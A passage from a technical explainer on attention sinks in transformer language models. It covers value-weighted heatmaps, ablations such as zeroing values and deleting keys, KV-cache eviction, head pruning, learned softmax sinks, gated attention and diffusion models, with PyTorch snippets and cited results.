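The rows of a value-weighted map have no fixed total, so the plot needs a new colour range. Dividing each row by its total can make a small contribution look large. For example, if a row has a weight of 0.99 on a message of length 0.02 and a weight of 0.01 on a message of length 1, the first cell makes up 66% of the total and would look bright again, although the head adds almost nothing there.

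Whether a value vector's length counts as small depends on the layer. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that in Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 could be the longest in layer 0 but the shortest in layer 27. It's safer to compare the length at position 1 with the lengths at other positions in the same head.

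The map also doesn't show the messages' directions. In the example above, the head's output has a length of 0.58 if the two messages point the same way and 0.22 if they point in opposite directions. So the length of the actual output, `(A @ message).norm(dim=-1)`, is worth printing beside each row.

Kobayashi and colleagues tried the method on BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very high weights on [SEP], a marker that ends each passage, and had suggested that these heads were doing nothing. In 992 sequences from Wikipedia, [SEP] still had high weights but contributed little. Its weight and the length of its message had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the heads that attended to it most tended to receive the shortest messages from it. This is good evidence for the no-op reading, though BERT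 has no causal mask and [SEP] isn't the first token.

Common words also had short message vectors in BERT, so a column that fades in a value-weighted map may belong to a common word rather than a sink.

### Value length and output rank

A short value vector at position 1 suggests a no-op, while one of ordinary length suggests a broadcast sink, which adds a shared vector to many positions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* also lists nearly parallel head outputs as a sign of a broadcast sink. This happens when every query puts almost all its weight on the same key, which makes every output close to a multiple of the same vector.

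The paper measures this with the stable rank. Stack the head's outputs as the rows of a matrix U and find its singular values, which measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

Outputs of (2, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 0) are all multiples of one vector, so their stable rank is 1. Outputs of (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a stable rank of 2. Continuing the code above:

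```python
U = (A @ message)[1:]                # skip the compulsory row 1
s = torch.linalg.svdvals(U)
stable_rank = (s ** 2).sum() / s[0] ** 2
ratio = size[0] / size[1:].median()
```

This needs a longer text than "The cat sat on", because a matrix with three rows can't have a stable rank above 3.

The test needs both numbers because a no-op sink's small remaining output comes mostly from other tokens and can have any rank. If the value at position 1 has an ordinary length but the stable rank is well above 1, other tokens also contribute to the output, and neither label fits the whole head.

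The value length follows partly from the head's output. If a query puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the sink, its output has a length of at most δ, and no value is longer than V, then the paper proves that

length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink weight is 0.90, the output's length is at most 0.05 and the longest value vector has length 1, then the first token's value vector has length at most (0.05 + 0.10 × 1) / 0.90, or about 0.17. A head that is this bright in column 1 and outputs almost nothing must therefore have a short value vector there, because the other tokens share only a tenth of the weight and their values can't cancel a long one.

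The paper looked for both kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch like a token. In DINOv2-G, a large image model from Meta, the sinks formed two groups. One, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had ordinary value vectors and outputs with a stable rank near 1.

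These are image models without a causal mask, so the 0.2 shouldn't be used as a cutoff for language models. A sink in an image model can also gather information from the whole image before passing it on, which position 1 in a causal model can't do. If position 1 holds BOS, what it passes on is fixed, and only the weight it receives can vary. A later layer could still use that weight, for example as a sign that the head found no match.

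### Zeroing the value or deleting the key

Value length and stable rank describe what a head does, but they don't show whether the rest of the model depends on it. For that, researchers change the head and measure the effect on its outputs or the model's predictions. Three common changes have very different effects on the BOS and "cat" row from above:

| Change | Weight on BOS | Weight on "cat" | Length of output |
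|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Set the BOS value to zero | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Delete the BOS key | – | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Set the whole head's output to zero | – | – | 0 |

Zeroing BOS's value removes its contribution to the head's output and leaves the other attention weights unchanged. Deleting its key renormalises the other weights, multiplying them by 10 if BOS had a weight of 0.90 and by 100 if it had 0.99. Deletion can therefore have a large effect because BOS was keeping the other weights small, even if its value contributes nothing.

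In GPT-2, a hook can zero the value at position 1 for the chosen head:

```python
def zero_value(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    start = 2 * 768 + head * d
    output[:, 0, start:start + d] = 0
    return output

handle = block.attn.c_attn.register_forward_hook(zero_value)
with torch.no_grad():
    changed = model(**inputs).logits
handle.remove()
```

Comparing `changed` with `out.logits` shows how much the predictions moved. Alternatively, you can delete the key by setting the head's scores in column 1 to minus infinity before the softmax. The masking has to start at row 2 because row 1 has no other key.

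*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* applied both changes to a small model with one layer and one head. Each input had 32 positions, starting with a fixed token. For some queries, the head had to leave the residual stream unchanged. For the others, it had to cancel the stream, which takes a large output. The queries that needed no change put 99.3% of their attention weight on the fixed token, and the others put 1.2% there. The fixed token's message had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

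| Change at the fixed token | Task error | Change in idle outputs | Change in active outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero its value | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Delete its key | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |
| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |

We would expect a no-op sink to produce this pattern, in which deletion does harm even though zeroing doesn't. The last row confirms that the high weight would transmit a large vector if there were one.

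A second model, with two layers, had to find one particular token in each input and add a transformed copy of it to every position. Both layers learned to attend to that token, with average weights of 93% and 97%. Zeroing the token's value in the first layer raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37, and zeroing it in the second raised the error to 3.07.

The researchers then replaced the token's value with the corresponding value from a different input. In the second layer, every position changed towards the other input's content, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the ideal change, compared with only 0.16 in the first layer. So two layers can have similar bright columns and both fail when their values are zeroed, even though only one passes on the content that reaches the output. Zeroing shows only that a value is needed, so swapping is a better test of whether it carries specific information.

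The pretrained image models gave similar results for no-op sinks. Zeroing their values changed the final vectors very little, while removing attention to them changed the vectors much more. For broadcast sinks, both changes had large effects. But replacing a sink's value with the head's average sink value, or with a sink value from another image, had much less effect than inserting an ordinary value. These sinks therefore broadcast largely the same information for every image.

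The swap test is informative only when the two texts start with different tokens. If both start with BOS, their values at position 1 are identical, so swapping them changes nothing, whatever the head's role. For a text that starts with BOS, zeroing the value is the better choice, and it tests whether the model depends on a fixed vector from that position.

### Evicting the first tokens

The best-known deletion experiment on language models came from an attempt to process very long texts with less memory and computation. Xiao and colleagues tried keeping only recent tokens in the KV cache and found that predictions became far worse as soon as the first tokens were dropped.

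They measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. These are the results for Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

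Replacing the first four tokens of a book with line breaks works almost as well as keeping them, so their meaning can't be the main reason they affect predictions thousands of words later. Xiao and colleagues use the softmax to explain why the model collapses when the first tokens are removed. Those tokens account for most of the denominator, so removing them greatly inflates the other attention weights.

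Eviction removes the first positions' keys and values together, so eviction alone can't show whether the model also needs a fixed vector from those positions. Keeping the keys and zeroing only the values would test for that need separately.

The damage also depends on the model. Without the first tokens, perplexity rose from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B, but from 9.59 to 3,359.95 in Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B also needed more than one early token, with perplexity falling from 11.88 with one to 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model spread its sink over several positions because its training texts had no consistent first token.

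"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested whether a dedicated token could serve as the attention sink by training two models of 160 million parameters, one with a special learned token at the start of every text. That model reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only the learned token kept in the cache, while the ordinary model reached 18.49 with one early token kept and 18.05 with two. When no early tokens were kept, perplexity rose to 27.87 for the ordinary model and 1,235 for the model trained with the learned token. A dedicated sink token therefore works well as long as it stays in the cache.

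### Removing whole heads

If a bright first column means a head is idle, removing the head should do little harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tested this on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B by removing one head at a time and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing a head with high attention to BOS left accuracy close to its original level. Removing a head with low attention to BOS had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

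The paper's next experiment removed many heads at once, starting with those that attended most to BOS. The table shows average accuracy across eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.21 → 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.31 → 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 → 0.694 | 10.18 → 13.61 |
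| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 7.71 → 20.55 |

In the Llama model, accuracy fell by only four points, but perplexity nearly tripled. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which of a few answers the model rates most likely, while perplexity depends on the probability of every token in a text. Some of the removed heads evidently helped the model predict text but weren't needed for most of the multiple-choice tests. MMLU was an exception, with accuracy falling from 0.653 to 0.524.

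On the same model, another method that chose components by their weights and activations achieved a better perplexity (10.75) but a worse average accuracy (0.572). Which heads count as expendable therefore depends on whether the test measures perplexity or accuracy.

In deeper layers, high attention to BOS was a reliable sign that a head was expendable. Some early layers in Llama-3.1-8B also had high attention to BOS, but removing their heads sometimes lowered accuracy.

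Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared first-token attention with other ways of finding idle heads. They tested 12 scores on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each input, they zeroed the output of every head that a score flagged as idle, then found the largest share of heads they could switch off while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best other score |
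|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The best score for most models was the average length of a head's output, divided by the average for its layer. This fits the arithmetic of value-weighted maps, because a head can have a small output without a first-token stripe if it attends to several tokens with short value vectors. A stripe also doesn't guarantee a small output, since the head's remaining attention may go to tokens with long value vectors.

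The comparison slightly favours the other scores, because the second column shows the best of 11 for each model, chosen on the same test. That advantage is far too small to explain the gap for OLMo-2. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, only about 15% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.077 on MMLU, so the model had few first-token stripes.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed the same heads for every text, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a new set for each text. Removing the same heads every time is the harsher test, because a head that is idle on one text may be active on another. Switching a head off only in the rows where it is idle would most closely match a row-by-row reading of the heatmap, but neither study did this.

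### Whether position 1 carries information

Some recent papers argue that sinks do more than absorb attention. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that take in audio and video as well as text. The sinks' key and value vectors were shorter than those of other tokens but had a consistent structure. Setting the largest dimension of the sink's key to zero reduced attention to the sink and lowered performance on two audio-visual benchmarks.

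The paper concludes that the sink's key carries information that shapes attention, which is a different claim from the sink's value carrying content. Changing the key moves attention weight to other tokens, much as deleting the sink does, so the no-op account also predicts a drop in performance.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that BOS carries no information about the input. Zhu and colleagues changed this by removing the mask from row 1 in a single layer while the model processed the prompt. In that layer, the top row of the heatmap extends across the full width. In all later layers, the vector at position 1 depends on the whole prompt, and every later token can attend to it.

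They tested this on four models that accept images and text, without retraining them. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points compared with the unmodified models given the same step-by-step prompting. The standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.5 points, so the gains are modest, but they appeared in all four models.

These gains suggest that some heads can pass on content from position 1 if there is any. However, the change also weakened the sink and shifted attention towards the prompt tokens, which could have improved the answers by itself. Either way, the result applies to a modified model, not an ordinary causal one.

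The case that sinks carry information is stronger at later positions, which can attend to the text before them. *Attention Sinks* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of later tokens, its value tags them with a shared vector, and deeper layers can then tell which tokens belong together. In the head the paper plots, two sinks divided the tokens into groups, and the grouping was still visible in the residual stream of deeper layers. The paper suggests that the earlier accounts are correct for the first-token sink and that tagging applies to sinks that form later in the text.

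### Attention as explanation

The debate over what attention weights explain began well before researchers studied sinks in language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested text classifiers built from a recurrent network with an attention layer on top. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. For many texts, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction.

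Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would produce them. When they trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights, the results varied by dataset. They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler model without a recurrent network to mix the words. The original weights helped this model more than the alternative ones did, so they contained information about which words mattered. On some datasets, though, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little about the predictions there.

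The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace's results support the claim that a row of weights is not the only possible account of a prediction, which is compatible with Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence that learned weights can still be informative. Both papers studied small classifiers, so neither directly settles how to read an attention head in a large language model.

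The first claim also follows from the arithmetic of a single head. Suppose a row has 1,000 keys and the value vectors have 64 numbers. A different set of weights gives exactly the same output if it satisfies 65 equations, one for each number in the output and one requiring the weights to sum to 1. That leaves at least 935 independent directions in which the weights can change slightly without changing the output. As a simple approximate case, moving weight between two keys whose value vectors are near zero barely changes the output.

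Some of the disagreement comes from treating the attention weight as a token's whole contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues studied a German-to-English translation model, where an attention map should link each English word to its German counterpart. Maps weighted by value length gave more accurate links than maps of the weights alone. A first-token stripe correctly shows where the head reads, but it doesn't show that the first token influenced the prediction.

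### Query-key attributions

Value-weighted maps and ablations show what a head's attention does, but not why the head attended to a position. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe this as their biggest remaining question about attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question by splitting each attention score into parts.

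They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction that often has a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Because the score is a product of the query and the key, it splits into one term for each pair of features. If the query stream is a + b and the key stream is c + d, then

score = (a, c) + (a, d) + (b, c) + (b, d)

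where (a, c) is the score that a and c would produce alone. The full version also includes a constant term on each side and an error term for whatever the features miss. Rotary position embedding complicates the sum, since it adds positional information that isn't in the stream.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", and correctly continues with "Sally". A heatmap could show that certain heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The attributions show two reasons why they do: a general preference for names and a specific match for the names of aunts and uncles.

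The researchers tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in a selected 3% to 10% of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending. This could make a useful head look unnecessary when researchers remove heads one at a time.

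The method can also distinguish heads that attend between the same two tokens for opposite reasons. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses one group of heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group that do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The most useful terms to check for a first-token stripe are those between the constant part of the query and the features at position 1, which act like the query bias in GPT-2's sink circuit. Kamath and colleagues found a similar term in Haiku, where the constant part of the query matched general features of names and so raised some heads' attention scores for names regardless of the rest of the query.

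Kamath and colleagues point out that their method explains scores and not weights, which also depend on the scores of other positions. Suppose a query's score is 6 for BOS, all from a constant term, and 8 for "Sally", with 3 from the general match for names and 5 from the specific one. If these are the only two keys, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.88. Without the specific match, its score falls to 3 and its weight to 0.05, while the weight on BOS rises from 0.12 to 0.95. The score for BOS is 6 in both cases, so its attributions don't explain why the first column became bright. The cause is the missing term for "Sally", and the researchers don't yet have an automatic way to find such terms.

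## When the stripe is missing or falls on another token

Most heads in most open language models have a first-token stripe, so its absence from a heatmap usually has a specific cause. The input, the mask or the model's architecture can remove the stripe or move it to another column.

A useful first step is to find out where the attention went. This function returns the columns with the highest average weight in one head's grid, counting only the rows that can attend to each column:

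```python
def sink_columns(A, skip=16, top=5):
    A = A.float().cpu()
    rows = torch.arange(A.shape[0], 0, -1)   # rows per column
    mean = A.sum(dim=0) / rows
    return mean[:-skip].topk(top)            # columns count from 0
```

It leaves out the last 16 columns because they have so few rows that a single bright cell could dominate the average. The result, together with the row sums, narrows down the cause:

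| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No stripe, and the text starts without BOS | The model always had BOS in training | Add BOS and plot again |
| No column stands out, or a wide block of columns is bright | A long run of one token | Replace the run with varied tokens |
| Column 1 is bright at the top, then ends | A sliding window | Use a text shorter than the window |
| The stripe is on column 2, 3 or 4 | A bidirectional prefix | Look for nonzero cells above the diagonal |
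| Extra stripes start further along the text | Sinks on later tokens | Compare their hidden states with position 1 |
| Rows add up to less than 1 | A learned sink in the softmax | Plot the missing share as a column |
| Rows add up to 1, but few heads have a stripe | Gated attention | Multiply each row by its gate |

### One token repeated

Besides the natural text and random tokens described earlier, Gu and colleagues tested text made of one randomly chosen token repeated throughout.

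| Model | How it encodes word order | Sink rate, natural text | Sink rate, one token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Learned position vectors | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Rotary | 97.5% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Rotary | 92.5% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Rotary | 99.0% | 0% |

The proof in the paper's appendix explains the zeros. It extends the earlier argument about a doubled BOS token to a whole text made of one repeated token. With rotary position embedding, identical tokens start with identical vectors. Averaging their values gives the same result at every position, whatever the attention weights are. The feed-forward part then receives the same input at every position and produces the same output, so the vectors stay identical through every layer.

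If position 1 develops massive activations, every other position does too, so they all act as sinks and share the weight that one column would normally receive. In a model with no position encoding, each weight in row i is 1/i, the even spread described earlier. On 64 tokens, this leaves every column with far too little weight to count as a sink.

With rotary embedding, the weights can differ, but the scores depend only on the distance between query and key, so any pattern in the heatmap must run parallel to the diagonal. For a stripe to appear in column 1, the greatest distance in each row would need the highest score. Each new row adds a greater distance, so the score would have to keep rising with distance.

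Gu and colleagues also prove that no weight in row i can exceed

e^(2ξ) / (e^(2ξ) + i − 1)

where ξ is the score that the query and key would have if they pointed the same way. This limit falls to 0 as the text grows, but it can be loose on short texts. In row 64 it is 0.10 if ξ is 1 and 0.86 if ξ is 3. The 0% in the table is therefore a stronger result than the limit alone guarantees.

GPT2-XL keeps most of its sinks because its position vectors make the starting vectors different. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the position vectors of positions 1 and 5 in a text of repeated tokens. The sink rate fell from 62.3% to 1.4% at position 1 and rose to 57.6% at position 5. When they gave position 1 another position's vector without swapping, the sink shrank and didn't reappear elsewhere. These results match the circuit in the smallest GPT-2, which also starts from the position vector.

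A long run of one repeated word can create sinks even if the text starts normally. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-2 a BOS token and a short prefix, followed by 500 copies of one word. As the run grew longer, the first attention layer's output at the latest copy approached its output for that word alone at position 1.

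This happens because the prefix has a fixed length, so its share of the attention shrinks as copies are added. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 5 prefix tokens and 5 copies puts 50% of its weight on the copies. With 500 copies, it puts 99% there, and its output is almost exactly what a lone copy would produce. This also fits Li and colleagues' explanation of why position 1 stands out, since averaging identical vectors doesn't pull them towards the mean of ordinary text.

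In the next layer, the feed-forward neurons that normally amplify the first token amplify the late copies too. Yona and colleagues set these neurons to zero, which removed much of the excess vector length at BOS and in the run. In the middle layers of the unmodified model, repeated copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. The heatmap of such a text shows a block of bright columns at the run, and column 1 may look dim beside it.

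### Windows and prefixes

In a layer with a sliding window, the stripe stops at the last row that can still attend to position 1. If the sink moved to the earliest token visible in each row, the heatmap would show a bright line along the lower edge of the band, parallel to the diagonal. Gu and colleagues found no such sink in the models they trained with windows, and they made similar observations in Mistral-7B, a released model with a sliding window.

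In row 500 of a layer with a window of 100, the earliest visible token is at position 401. That token has already averaged information from many tokens, so its key is ordinary, and being at the edge of the window doesn't make it a sink.

You can check whether a window is responsible by running the head on a text shorter than the window, or by averaging only the rows that can attend to position 1. If the stripe is missing there too, the window may still be the cause, because training with a small window prevents sinks from forming.

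A bidirectional prefix lets the sink form on any prefix token. In Gu and colleagues' model with a 5-token prefix, massive activations appeared on whichever token became the sink. For such a model, the sink rate for column 1 alone can be misleadingly low. Computing a rate for each prefix column, using only the rows below the prefix, avoids this.

### Stripes on later tokens

Some heatmaps have extra stripes on punctuation, line breaks or other tokens with little meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists initial tokens, strong delimiters and words with weak meaning as the usual sinks in causal language models.

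Many of these later sinks behave like the first token, starting in the same layer and lasting through most of the network. The first period or line break in LLaMA2-7B is one example. DeepSeek-14B, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning texts, also has sinks of this kind at the first two tokens of the chat template after BOS, so its stripe is three columns wide.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes another kind of sink, which starts in the middle layers. In one text from DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,121, 2,769 and 9,531 looked ordinary up to layer 22. From then on, their hidden states had far larger norms than average and their keys and values had smaller ones, as at BOS. Secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and received less attention than BOS.

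The paper ran the same 30 mathematical reasoning texts through many models and counted the positions whose hidden state came to point in nearly the same direction as the hidden state at BOS. The last column below gives the paper's totals divided by 30, which is the average count per text.

| Model | First-token sink starts | Secondary sinks mostly start | Secondary sinks per text |
|---|---|---|---|
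| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 1 | – | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 2 | – | 0 |
| DeepSeek-14B | Layer 4 | Layer 22 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 6 | Layer 16 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Layer 6 | Layers 8 and 9 | 255 |
| Qwen3-32B | Layer 6 | Layers 7 to 9 | 1,124 |

Nearly all the models with secondary sinks were Qwen models or models derived from them. In Qwen3-14B, line breaks made up 20% of the secondary sinks and the digits 0 and 1 another 24%, though digits are common in mathematical texts anyway. The counts are based on direction rather than attention, so not every counted position has a visible stripe.

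A feed-forward block in the middle of the model turns some other tokens into sinks. In layer 22 of DeepSeek-14B, the block's input at a token that would become a sink had little similarity to the BOS direction, but its output was almost fully aligned with that direction. Earlier layers had largely determined which tokens would become sinks. When the researchers replaced such a token's vectors in an earlier layer with those of an average token, the sink often failed to form. Replacing the vectors at later layers prevented the sink more often.

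The function of these secondary sinks is less certain. They appear at about the depth where attention to BOS is weakest, and the paper suggests that they compensate for it. The evidence is only a correlation across layers, and the paper doesn't test whether BOS regains the attention when the secondary sinks are removed.

The paper also suggests that secondary sinks support reasoning, because they are far more common after training on mathematics. Qwen2-7B had 7 in the 30 texts, and Qwen2-Math-7B had 68,709. But the paper's table lists different rotary embedding bases for the two models (1,000,000 and 10,000, respectively), so mathematical training may not be the only cause. It is still unclear how secondary sinks affect a model's answers.

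This code, which uses the model and input loaded earlier, lists the positions that resemble position 1 in each layer:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)

for layer, h in enumerate(out.hidden_states):
    h = h[0].float()
    sim = torch.cosine_similarity(h, h[:1], dim=-1)
    print(layer, (sim > 0.95).nonzero().flatten().tolist())
```

The threshold of 0.95 comes from the paper. Index 0 is always in the list, and the first line also includes every later copy of the first token. A secondary sink first appears partway down. With a Llama model and a text of one repeated token, the list includes every position in every layer.

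Criteria based on attention can miss later sinks. Su and colleagues give one that counts a token as a sink if its column sum exceeds the average column sum times a large factor, such as 1,000. Each row adds up to 1, so the average column sum is always 1, and no column can add up to more than the number of tokens. With a factor of 1,000, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can count as a sink.

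Moving a token is a simple way to test whether its stripe depends on the token itself or on its position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that sinks followed the token in NLLB-200, which is a translation model, not a causal language model. The language tag and punctuation marks attracted attention wherever they appeared.

### A learned sink in the softmax

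Some models, as mentioned earlier, have a learned sink in the softmax. In gpt-oss, it is a number, b, for each head that joins the row of scores before the softmax. As *Heads of Security* (2026) describes, the model then discards the share that b receives without renormalising the other weights. The weight of key j in row i is

Aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^b + e^(sᵢ₁) + e^(sᵢ₂) + … + e^(sᵢᵢ))

where sᵢⱼ is the attention score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites an earlier proposal by Miller, "Attention is off by one", which adds a constant 1 to the denominator. That is the same formula with b fixed at 0.

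Suppose that the row for "cat" has scores of 3, 0 and 1, and that b is 4:

| | BOS | The | cat | Learned sink | Sum over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | |
| Weight in standard attention | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 | – | 1 |
| Weight with the learned sink | 0.256 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.696 | 0.304 |

The top-left cell is a quick test for this design. In standard attention it is always 1, but here the denominator for row 1 has a second term. If the cell's score is 3 and the second term is e⁴, the weight is e³ / (e³ + e⁴), or about 0.27.

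Renormalising the three token weights would be a mistake. It gives 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114 again, which is the heatmap of a head without the learned sink. A fairer plot keeps the weights as they are and adds the missing share as a column of its own:

```python
A = A.float()
learned = 1 - A.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
full = torch.cat([learned, A], dim=-1)     # rows add up to 1 again
```

The extra column needs a label that can't be mistaken for a token, such as "learned sink".

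A learned sink doesn't always remove the first-token stripe. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still attends heavily to BOS, especially in its middle layers. This attention rises and falls from layer to layer, probably because layers with a local window alternate with layers that can attend to the whole text.

The paper's hypothesis is that the model still uses BOS to add a constant vector because the learned sink has no value vector. Gu and colleagues' experiments cast some doubt on this, because a learned key with a value of zero was enough to remove the first-token sinks from their small models.

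Another possible explanation is that a learned key can match some queries better than others, while b is the same for every query in a head. The models also differ greatly in size, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

### Gated attention

A gate lets a head switch itself off after the softmax. The model computes a number between 0 and 1 from the residual stream at the query position and multiplies the head's output by it. In its simplest form, the calculation is

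gᵢ = sigmoid(w · xᵢ)

output at i = gᵢ × (Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢᵢvᵢ)

where xᵢ is the stream at position i and w is a learned vector. A gate close to 0 makes the output a no-op wherever the attention goes, so the head doesn't need a token with a short value. Ran-Milo notes that sinks don't appear in gated attention, citing Qiu and colleagues (2025), and limits the claim that sinks are necessary to softmax attention without a gate.

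A gated head's heatmap can mislead in the opposite way to a first-token stripe. In the table below, the same row of attention weights has a gate of 0.9 in one text (w · x = 2.2) and 0.018 in another (w · x = −4).

| | BOS | The | cat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Weight × gate of 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.720 | 0.9 |
| Weight × gate of 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

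An ordinary heatmap shows a weight of 0.80 on "cat" in both texts, although the head adds almost nothing in the second. The row sums don't show the difference either, because the gate acts after the softmax and each row still sums to 1. A fair plot multiplies each row by its gate, keeps the colour range from 0 to 1 and adds a column for 1 − gᵢ. If `g` is the vector of gates, the scaled map is `A * g[:, None]`.

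Some gates have a separate number for each entry of the head's output, so no single factor applies to the row. In that case, a value-weighted map can include the gate:

cell (i, j) = Aᵢⱼ × ‖(gᵢ ⊙ vⱼ) W_O‖

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Comparing the length of the head's output before and after the gate also gives one summary number per row.

### Which models use which design

Su and colleagues report that gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash, an open model from Xiaomi, add a learned number to the softmax denominator in each head. DeepSeek-V4 also has a learned sink. Su and colleagues describe gated attention as one of the newest ways to reduce sinks, and say it improves performance and helps when storing models at low precision.

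A model's family name isn't a reliable guide, because developers change the design between versions and sometimes between layers. Listing the parameters of one attention layer is safer:

```python
attn = model.model.layers[0].self_attn
for name, p in attn.named_parameters():
    print(name, tuple(p.shape))
```

This check works for models that the Transformers library organises like Llama. In gpt-oss, the list includes a parameter called `sinks` with one number per head. A gate may have its own matrix or share one with the queries. If it shares one, the query matrix has more outputs than the number of heads times the length of a query. In models with several layer types, each type needs its own check.

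### Sinks that move in diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. Each position can attend to all the others, so the heatmap is a full square, and every step produces a new one.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) covers three diffusion models and reports that sinks often move between steps. In LLaDA-8B, sinks usually formed on punctuation, spaces and end-of-sequence tokens, and one appeared at step 96 and was gone at step 97. In Dream-7B, which was built from a causal model, they tended to start at the rightmost masked token and move left. In MMaDA-8B, they mostly stayed in place.

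Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, measured how far the sinks' average position shifted during generation. The variance was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They describe a general drift from earlier to later positions, which matches what Rulli and colleagues found for LLaDA but not what they found for Dream.

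In Rulli and colleagues' tests, blocking attention to the sinks lowered performance only slightly, whereas causal models can fail completely without their sinks. But *One Token Is Enough* (2026) argues that the sinks' movement makes generation less stable, and adds a dedicated sink token to hold the attention in one place. A heatmap for these models needs a step number as well as layer and head numbers, because a stripe at one step is weak evidence of where attention will collect at the next.
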